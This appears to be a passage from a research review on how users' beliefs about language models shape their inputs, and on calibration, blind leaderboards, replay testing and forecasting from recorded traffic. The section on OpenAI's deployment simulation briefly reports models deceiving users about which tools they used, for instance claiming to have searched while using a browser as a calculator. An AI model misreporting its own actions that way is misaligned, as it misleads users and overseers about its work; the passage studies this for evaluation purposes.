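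It still matters whether errors fall where people expect them, and the survey contains clear cases where they didn't. Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly, which made people more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it then got the sum wrong. It also kept track of which football player was in which position in one problem and failed at an almost identical one.

### Judging people and judging models

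If people expect machines to fail where people fail, they should be better at predicting how people perform than how machines do. Vafa and colleagues tested this on a small scale with high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles about the order of three objects. They collected 300 answers from 15 people and others from language models. Other respondents then saw one answer and judged whether the same person or model would get another question right. These respondents knew that the answers came from both people and AI systems, but not which was which.

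The respondents were better at predicting whether people would be right than whether language models would. When they expected a person to be right, the person usually was, and people's accuracy rose steadily with the respondents' confidence. The link between confidence and accuracy was less clear for language models.

Respondents didn't know whether they were judging a person or a model, so they must have applied the same reasoning to both, and special beliefs about machines can't explain why it worked better on people. Part of the explanation may be that the 15 people differed in ability, so one right answer was a clue to how able that person was. With so few people and only two kinds of question, the result may not hold more widely.

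### Where models fail and where people would

Nobody seems to have repeated the eight-model comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, but many newer studies compare models' errors with what people find difficult. This is only an indirect measure of what people expect of a model, since someone who knows that models miscount objects will not be surprised when one does, even though people find counting easy. The measure is reasonable for people who know little about a model, because they are the most likely to assume that it finds the same things difficult as they do.

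In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting text. They rated each question's difficulty by the percentage of people expected to fail it. The models made more errors on harder questions, as a user would hope. But with few exceptions, they still made errors on even the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty.

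The newer models in that study also gave wrong answers where older ones had given no usable answer. A plausible wrong answer is harder for users to notice than an evasive reply. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, the checkers often accepted wrong ones. They were reliable only on easy additions and many of the anagrams.

Those models are now several generations old, and none of them used extended reasoning. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested 18 recent models on tasks meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% of the answers right. The tasks came in families of four near-identical versions. When a family counted as solved only if a model got all four versions right four times each, the best five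 solved between 80.5% and 92.4% of the families.

A failure on one version was also a poor predictor of failure on the other three. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of solving a given version four times in a row. If failures on different versions were unrelated, it would do this for all four versions in a family 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of the time, and the actual figure was 80.5%. Someone who sees such a model miscount the chairs in one photograph and stops asking it to count chairs will usually be giving up on something it can do.

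The models also tended to be less accurate on the kinds of task that people did better on. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76% right) and best on visual ones (84%), while the models got 98% of the mathematical and rule-following tasks right and 83% of the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People struggled most with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which were among the tasks the models got wrong most often.

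The researchers' choice of tasks probably explains some of that negative correlation. They kept a task only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it and reviewers thought the failure would look absurd. This favors tasks that are easy for people and hard for models, so human and model difficulty will look more opposed than they are in ordinary use.

Studies that chose their tasks differently suggest that people's sense of difficulty predicts difficulty for models better within one type of task than across types. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) measured a puzzle's difficulty for people by how long they took and for models by how much reasoning they wrote out. Within a type of puzzle, the average correlations between the two measures were 0.59 to 0.72. Across all types together, the correlation was negative, because arithmetic puzzles were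 the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for models.

Within one kind of task, the agreement between human difficulty and model errors is often weaker than that. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used the *New York Times* Spelling Bee and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between how hard people found a word and how often models missed it. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested models' understanding of deliberately confusing code and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 for small reasoning models and almost none for other models.

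Experts' explicit judgements can also help indicate how well models will perform. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments, and asked experts how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. The models did better on the predictions that experts rated as easier, but the models' own ratings matched their accuracy poorly. The owner may therefore be right that a delicate email is riskier to hand over than a routine one, but wrong about whether the model is better at emails or at reading a chart.

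It isn't clear whether better models fail in more human ways. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children on six tasks, and the better models' results were closer to the children's pattern of difficulty. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that on visual puzzles, stronger models' errors were harder for a computer to tell from people's. But in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning about cause and effect, the strongest models were more accurate than people and matched their pattern of answers less well. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also concludes that as models' reasoning improves, what is hard for them differs more from what is hard for people.

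### Recognising a wrong answer

People can correct a mistaken belief about a model only if they notice when the model is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

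The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The AUC for people's estimates was only 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates for GPT-3.5 differed from its success rate by about 29 points on average, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. The choice of questions probably made the overestimate larger. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models answered with low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the full set right. Someone who knew roughly how accurate it usually is would therefore have overestimated its score.

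Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who mistakes a long, wrong answer for a right one trusts the model more when she should trust it less, and that affects what she sends it next.

### Telling people what a model can do

Having the model state its confidence in words can narrow the gap. Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's estimates followed the wording closely. The wording was unrelated to the model's internal confidence, so the researchers tested the effect of matching the two by keeping only the ratings where they happened to match. In that subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better for all three models.

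This was a simulation in which no participant used a model whose wording was consistently honest, so it doesn't show how people would respond to such a model over time. People's own answers to the questions also didn't improve, because most people knew too little to do better than the model. Knowing that a model's answer is doubtful helps only someone who can get an answer another way, such as the owner when she can write the email herself.

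Explanations may help people more than probabilities do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the American law school entrance exam with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answer got 48.5% right. Adding its predicted probabilities didn't improve accuracy (47.0%), but adding an explanation written by a language model raised it to 72.5%. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations had not helped people spot errors. The results may differ because readers can check an argument about a logic question against the text, but can't check a claim about a fact they don't know.

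A warning attached to an answer also comes too late to affect whether the owner sends the request. An earlier warning would require the model to predict its own success, and models have been poor at this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three companies how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although newer Claude models did so less than older ones. The experiment tested models only without extended reasoning.

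A separate program may predict a model's success better than the model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained one on several models' past right and wrong answers. For a model not in the training data, the program predicted success better than the model's own stated confidence did. The program generalized less well to new sets of questions than to new models, so it would be least dependable for unfamiliar kinds of requests, where the owner most needs help.

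Developers could also publish a profile of what a model is good and bad at. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, measure each ability against people:

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

They cap z at a limit such as ±3 so that one extreme result can't dominate the profile. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 points on a mathematics competition where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its z is 1.99. It scored 41% on a set of visual puzzles where people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so its z there is −1.02.

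A model's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of its z values. It is 0 for a model that is equally far above or below people at everything. On these two tests, the index is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which improved more on the visual puzzles than on the mathematics. These figures only illustrate the calculation. Two tests are too few to describe a model, and the people who enter mathematics competitions are a more select group than the people who solved the puzzles.

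Morris and colleagues also propose comparing a model's benchmark profile with the profile that users perceive. A large difference could mean that users don't know how to get good results from the model, or that the benchmarks don't resemble users' work. This is close to comparing b(x|f) with actual success for each ability. They haven't tried the comparison with users, and they acknowledge that profiles might confuse people.

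A comparison with people also doesn't show how often the model will succeed, which is what the owner needs to know. Suppose people average 99% on a simple task, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a model scores 96%. Its z is −3, the worst possible, but 96% may still be good enough for her.

Broad categories can mislead as well. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance varied greatly between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, so it was risky to infer success on one from success on another. If a profile rated a model highly for "writing" because it was good at summaries, the owner might hand over her emails too. Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" took the opposite approach by making an AI seem less human, which gave people less reason to assume that it had human strengths.

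### Making the model easier to predict

Developers can also change the model to match what people already believe about it, most directly by removing failures on tasks that people consider easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, letting models reason for longer before answering often removed such failures. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 63.1% of task families without an error at low effort and 80.5% at high effort. But nearly all of the improvement was in text and symbols. Its score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks and by 3 points on visual tasks, where most of the remaining errors are.

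Zhou and colleagues suggest using human expectations to train models, but leave testing this to future work. A developer would collect data to identify errors on questions people expect to be easy and errors people fail to notice, then penalise both more heavily in training. The model would also learn to decline questions beyond its ability.

Updating a model can also make a user's accurate beliefs about it out of date. Bansal and colleagues (2019) proposed training each new version with an extra penalty for errors on inputs the old version got right. A larger penalty preserves more of the old successes but usually lowers overall accuracy. On three datasets, they found that this method could produce updates that were more compatible with the old version and still accurate. Their experiment with workers suggests that such updates also help users.

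Preserving a model's old successes keeps users' correct beliefs accurate, but it doesn't stop users from forming new false beliefs. In the calculus example, Model 2 kept all of Model 1's successes, but its new successes led the user to expect others that it didn't have. To prevent this, a developer would have to consider what each new ability will lead people to assume, as well as what they have already learned.

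In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) make a model's failures easier for testers to forecast. A company may test a model on thousands of inputs before users send it billions, so testing may miss the worst failures. An existing method gives each test input a risk score for how close the model came to failing. It then fits a straight line to the highest scores and extends it to estimate the worst case among many more inputs. On offensive prompts from real users, this method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models in the study.

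The researchers trained the models to fit the forecast rather than improving the forecast itself. They repeatedly divided a large set of inputs into a small "test" group and a large "deployment" group, forecast the deployment group's worst scores from the test group, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. To stop a model from becoming predictable by becoming worse, they allowed only adjustments that lowered a risk score. The squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. On the offensive prompts, a gentler form of the training reduced a small model's error by a factor of about 3 in a typical case.

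These models became more predictable to an evaluator who had a list of risk scores, but nobody measured whether users' beliefs became more accurate. The forecast estimates how severe the worst failure will be, but it doesn't identify which request will cause it. A user who has a model write her emails could know that one in ten thousand will be a disaster and still not know which one to write herself.

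## How can an evaluation account for inputs that depend on beliefs?

Evaluators can estimate what people would send to each model, or observe what they actually send. They can also reuse inputs that people wrote for another model, or before they knew which model would answer. All of these approaches are hardest to use before a release, when few people know enough about the new model to have beliefs about it.

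### Weighting a benchmark by beliefs

An evaluator can keep an existing benchmark and reweight its questions, which requires a survey of likely users. Respondents see what users would ordinarily know about a model, estimate how likely it is to succeed at each kind of task, and report how much of each kind of work they have. The evaluator applies a decision rule, such as a deployment threshold, to their answers to estimate h(x|f), the distribution of inputs that model f receives, and then uses importance weighting to calculate a separate set of question weights for each model.

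The resulting score estimates what Vafa and colleagues call human-deployed performance. Their own ranking of eight models didn't estimate this because it used random pairs of questions instead of the work people would give each model. It measured how well people's beliefs matched the models' answers.

Suppose an office has 50 summaries, 25 emails and 25 spreadsheet problems each week. The staff expect models A and B to be equally good at summaries and emails, but they have heard that B is excellent with spreadsheets.

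| | Jobs each week | Jobs given to A | A's success rate | Jobs given to B | B's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 50 | 40 | 90% | 40 | 90% |
| Emails | 25 | 10 | 80% | 10 | 80% |
| Spreadsheets | 25 | 5 | 40% | 20 | 60% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of the three tasks would score A at 70% and B at 77%. Weighting each model's results by the work it would receive gives A 84% (46 of 55 jobs) and B 80% (56 of 70). B would do more useful work, but a larger share of its answers would be wrong.

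The weighted ranking is only as accurate as the survey. If the staff gave B 10 spreadsheet problems instead of 20, B would succeed at 50 of 60 jobs, or 83%, and the two models would score almost the same. An evaluator should therefore report the scores for a range of plausible beliefs.

Weighting also makes a benchmark less informative. Zhao recommends checking the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted questions that would give an equally precise score. One common formula divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. If the benchmark has 100 questions of each kind, the effective sample size of its 300 questions is about 175 for A and 233 for B.

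A bigger problem arises when people give a model a kind of task that the benchmark lacks. Suppose the staff also give B 30 contracts to check each week, and the benchmark contains no contracts. B's success rate across all 100 jobs could be anywhere from 56%, if it gets every contract wrong, to 86%, if it gets every one right. A receives no contracts and stays at 84%, so the evaluator can't tell which model would have the higher success rate. Changing the benchmark's weights can't narrow that range, so the evaluator has to test B on some contracts.

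The weights also assume that the benchmark's emails are like the emails people would hand over. Staff may write the delicate ones themselves, in which case A and B would do better than their scores suggest. They may also word their requests differently from the benchmark. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted one Llama-2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Zhao therefore proposes separately estimating how often users have each kind of request and how often they phrase it in each way.

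### Random assignment and replay

An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on stated beliefs can watch what people do. The evaluator randomly assigns half of a group of volunteers to model A and half to model B, and tells each half what ordinary users would know about its model. The volunteers then decide which of their own tasks to hand over. Because the assignment is random, the two halves have similar work on average, so any systematic difference in what they send must come from the models, including what people have heard about them.

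The evaluator then replays each half's inputs on the other model. In the office example, the success rates would be:

| | Answered by A | Answered by B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs people sent to A | 83.6% | 85.5% |
| Inputs people sent to B | 74.3% | 80.0% |

B does better on both sets of inputs, but its users see a lower success rate than A's users. The numbers in the table are enough to split that difference into a part due to capability and a part due to selection, starting with either one.

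Jahani and colleagues carried out the replay part of this design with image generators, though they assigned people the pictures to reproduce. Because online models can change between the experiment and the replay, they reran every prompt on both generators at the same time, including the generator it was written for. They also made ten pictures from each prompt and averaged the scores, since the same prompt produces a different picture each time.

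Letting people bring their own work makes scoring harder. The person who asked for an email may be the only one who knows whether it suits the client, but she has seen only her own model's draft. The evaluator has to either show her the other model's draft, without saying which model wrote which, or use a judge who knows less about the client. The evaluator also needs a record of the tasks people chose not to give the model. Without it, a model that people trust with very little can look better than one that does most of their work.

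An evaluator can isolate the effect of beliefs by comparing only first messages. The evaluator can also let people choose their tasks while varying the description of the model independently of the model itself, as Morabito and colleagues did with the description.

### Replaying a conversation

Replay works well for a first message because no answer could have influenced it. It also worked for the later prompts in Jahani and colleagues' study because the generators kept no memory between prompts, so every prompt was complete in itself. Replay can fail in an ordinary conversation, where later messages often respond to the model's earlier answers. Suppose a business owner asks model A for an email, gets three paragraphs, and replies, "Cut the second paragraph and apologise less." If model B would have written a single paragraph with no apology, her reply makes no sense as a response to B.

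The evaluator can replay the rest of the conversation in two ways. One is to send B the owner's messages one at a time and let B write its own answers in between, which leads to mismatches like this one. The other is to give B the whole recorded conversation, including A's answers, and score only what B writes next. The conversation is then coherent, but B starts from A's work, whether good or bad.

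In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's result depends on the conversation it receives. They built 490 scenarios in which a program plays a user whose requirements build up or change during a conversation. They then paired models that had passed a scenario with models that had failed it, each in its own conversation. When the failing model received the user messages from the passing model's conversation, it passed 45.8% of the time. When it received the entire conversation up to the last answer, it passed 62.5% of the time. Models that had passed failed 54.2% of the time when given the user messages from a failed conversation, and 60.4% of the time when given the entire conversation up to the last answer. When a model received material from its own earlier conversation, the verdict changed in at most 3.6% of cases.

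The conversation history can change which model ranks higher. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) used five long role-play conversations, keeping the user's messages and the plot fixed while varying the quality of the character's earlier replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro when those replies were well written, and below it when they were poor. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models use software tools in conversation, warns that if the recorded history contains only correct answers, a model can imitate them, which inflates its scores on later turns.

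A replay also can't include what the user would have written in response to the other model. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) states this limit on its own replays, which use only the messages users had already sent. Simulated users can react to each model, but they may not reflect people's beliefs about the models. Chen and colleagues designed their simulated user to respond the same way to the same kind of answer, whichever model wrote it. That makes the comparison fair, but it rules out a user who forgives one model's mistake and gives up on another after the same mistake.

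For whole conversations, the best evidence is therefore how often each randomly assigned group completed its work. Comparing these rates gives the total effect of switching models. Replaying the first messages can show how much of the difference was already present at the start of the conversation.

### Prompts written before people know the model

Blind comparison sites prevent beliefs about a particular model from influencing the first prompt. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models that the site has picked. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's site, which works in much the same way. That site also suggests prompts to visitors who can't think of one, but these account for less than 6% of queries.

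Visitors don't know which model will answer, so if the site is equally likely to pick either of two models, a first prompt is equally likely to reach either one. In the notation used so far, h(x|f) is the same for every f. The site therefore compares models on a common set of real prompts, which a fixed benchmark can't provide. But because visitors don't know the models' names, the site can't show how their choices would differ if they did. If the office staff used such a site, A and B would receive the same share of spreadsheet problems, and B would come out ahead.

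These prompts still depend on what people think of AI in general and on why they visit. Someone testing two models may ask a riddle she would never ask at work. Her later messages also depend on the answers she has seen.

Some sites hide the models' names only during the vote. In *DSArena* (2026), which compares models on data analysis, the user picks one model and the site adds a second. The user votes without knowing which analysis came from which model, but knew one of the models when setting the task. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that, on the French site, 19% of the votes with a clear winner came from pairs that users had selected themselves, and 72% from random pairs. Researchers should analyse these two groups separately. Comparing their prompts might reveal some selection, though people who pick their own models probably differ from those who don't. A cleaner test would show the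 models' names to a random share of visitors before they write anything.

### What expectations do to ratings

Hiding the models' names also keeps voters' expectations from biasing their votes. Morabito and colleagues asked participants to rate their model before and after using it. Ratings fell among those who had read an inflated description and rose among those who had read a modest one, but a gap remained between the two groups. The change in a person's rating was almost unrelated to the quality of their finished work, and much more closely related to whether the model had met their expectations. When the measure of met expectations was one standard deviation higher, the change in rating was about half a standard deviation more favourable.

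Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure "expectation management at least as much as model capability", but this is too strong for blind leaderboards. Their participants each used one model and had read a name and scores for it. A Chatbot Arena voter sees two answers without names, so a model's reputation can't easily win it votes. The finding applies more directly to app-store reviews, customer satisfaction surveys and any comparison in which people know what they are rating. For these, Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring people's expectations and adjusting for them. The link between met expectations and ratings is also a correlation between two opinions from the same person, and a good mood may have raised both.

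Even when votes are blind, regular voters may recognise a model from its style, and Morabito and colleagues leave open how much blinding helps in that case. Blinding also doesn't remove voters' expectations of AI as a whole. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena comparing models that had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so new voters can't fully explain the rise.

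The rise could have happened because voters became stricter, as the title says, or because they expected more from AI and started asking harder questions. The second would be a perception-dependent shift, driven by beliefs about AI in general. The analysis found the same rise after adjusting for the prompts' language, length and difficulty ratings, and among easy English prompts. That suggests voters became stricter, but the public data don't include the text of the prompts, so some increase in difficulty may have gone unnoticed.

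Either way, the change hardly affected which model won. When voters chose a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes showed no trend. A leaderboard based on such choices can therefore compare models fairly even while people's expectations rise, but the share of acceptable answers in 2023 can't be compared directly with the share in 2024. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models on the site as a reference. Correcting each model's results for the trend in other models' votes reduced the average monthly rise from 1.4 points to 0.2.

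### Testing on recorded traffic

A company that already has users can test its next model on the messages they sent to the last one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the most detailed published account of this approach. The researchers randomly sampled ChatGPT conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next answer, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools it had used. The researchers used the rate of each kind as a forecast and compared it with the actual rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four versions of GPT-5.

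When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For the categories where OpenAI also had a test made of deliberately difficult prompts, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for that test. They were less useful when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, they did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

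These results concern misbehaviour, most of it rare, not whether answers were correct. OpenAI says the method could simulate any property of a deployed model. Success at users' tasks would be an obvious property to forecast, but the forecast would assume that people will ask the new model what they asked the old one.

The office example shows how that can fail. Suppose A is the current model and B is its replacement. B succeeds on 85.5% of the requests recorded from A's users, which implies 8 failures a week. After the release, the staff hear that B is excellent with spreadsheets and give it 20 spreadsheet problems a week instead of 5. Its success rate is then 80%, and the staff see 14 failures a week, even though the forecast was accurate for the old requests. The recorded requests would also omit any tasks that nobody trusted A with.

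Williams and colleagues tested part of this assumption. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations recorded from users of GPT-5.2, and then from its own users. The model and the test environment were the same both times, so any difference came from the conversations. Among the 20 categories of misbehaviour, the largest difference in rates was a factor of about 2.5. Problems with the test environment caused much larger errors. One kind of misbehaviour, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, was 21 times as common as predicted.

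So the change in what people sent mattered less than the quality of the simulation, at least for this upgrade. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of one product, and people may have had similar beliefs about both. Events and the season also affect what people ask, so beliefs may account for only part of the factor of 2.5. The recorded conversations also contained the older model's answers, which causes the same problems as other borrowed histories. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do, which is when people's beliefs, and therefore their requests, would probably change most.

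Older recordings can give poor forecasts once people use models differently. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the test with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages. The forecasts were still useful for ordinary chat. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to long tasks with tools, which people rarely attempted in 2023, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Some of that difference is due to the lack of tools in the old conversations rather than to what people believed.

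Work with tools is also difficult to replay because it changes things outside the conversation. For example, an evaluator can't let an untested model delete real files to see whether it would. In a separate test on coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools' responses. They gave it access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and other records. With these, it imitated the tools well enough that another model could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones.

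A developer can rely less on old requests by first releasing the new model, under its real name and with its real announcement, to a small random group of users. Their requests would reflect what people believe about the new model, and the developer could use them to update the forecast before the full release. Volunteers would be a poor substitute because people who sign up for early access probably expect more of the model than others do.

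### Reliability claims with a date and a version

An evaluator can make a limited claim about particular users instead of asking how good a model is in general. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support service that handles billing disputes. The claim covers one version of the service and one population of customers, and it specifies what counts as a serious failure, such as giving materially wrong advice or disclosing private account details. The company accepts the service only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure.

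In Zhao's example, the estimated failure rate is 1.8%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 2.9%, so the company shouldn't accept the service yet. Twelve failures in 670 independent conversations would give roughly these figures. The service may well meet the standard, and more testing could show that it does.

The claim rests on an operational profile, the list of what customers ask and how often. Zhao recommends dating the profile, recording where it lacks data, and setting a review date. Changes to the service, its customers, what they ask or how the company judges the answers should prompt an earlier review. Between full assessments, the company can monitor the service more lightly. The mix of requests is well suited to this, because the company can count billing questions, for example, without judging whether the answers were right.

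This arrangement suits inputs that depend on beliefs because it calls for a new measurement when use changes, even if the software stays the same. To catch such changes early, the company could add to its list events that affect beliefs, such as a new name, an advertising campaign or a widely reported mistake. Zhao's proposal is a research plan, though, and nobody has yet tested all of it on a real service.

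Publishing the result can make it inaccurate by changing what people send. Suppose the support service fails on 1% of simple billing questions and 5% of refund disputes. If refund disputes make up 20% of conversations, the overall failure rate is 1.8%. After the company announces this figure, customers who used to phone about refunds trust the service enough to use it instead. Refund disputes rise to 50% of conversations, which raises the overall failure rate to 3.0%.

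If the company then announces 3.0%, cautious customers may go back to the phone, which brings the rate back down to 1.8%. With further announcements, the rate could alternate between the two indefinitely. But suppose customers respond gradually, so that the share of refund disputes falls in a straight line from 50% to 20% as the announced rate rises from 1.8% to 3.0%. If the company announced 2.4%, the share would be 35% and the actual rate would be 1% + 0.35 × 4%, or 2.4%, so the announcement would still be accurate after customers had acted on it.

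This idea underlies what Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon proved that such a self-consistent prediction always exists if the outcome responds to the prediction without sudden jumps. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that prediction, and measuring and announcing again may not lead to it. To find it, a company would have to know how customers respond to announcements. It could learn this by telling different groups different true facts about the service and comparing what they send.

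### What an evaluation report should state

A success rate is easier to interpret if the reader knows who produced the inputs and what those people believed at the time. An evaluation report should therefore give:

- who wrote the inputs, when, and whether they chose the tasks or the evaluator did
- which model they were using or expected to use, or that they didn't know
- what they had been told about it, including its name, price and any published scores, and how long they had used it
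- which work they kept for themselves, and which kinds of request the test didn't cover
- whether any inputs came from a conversation with a different model, and if so, whether the test included that model's answers
- what changes in the service, its users or its reputation would call for a new measurement.

The result for model B might read, "B succeeded on 85.5% of first messages that office staff sent to model A in May. The staff had used A for at least a month and had not heard of B. We have not tested B on contracts, or on requests from people who know its reputation for spreadsheets." Anyone choosing between the models could then see that the figure may be too high for an office that plans to use B mainly for spreadsheets.
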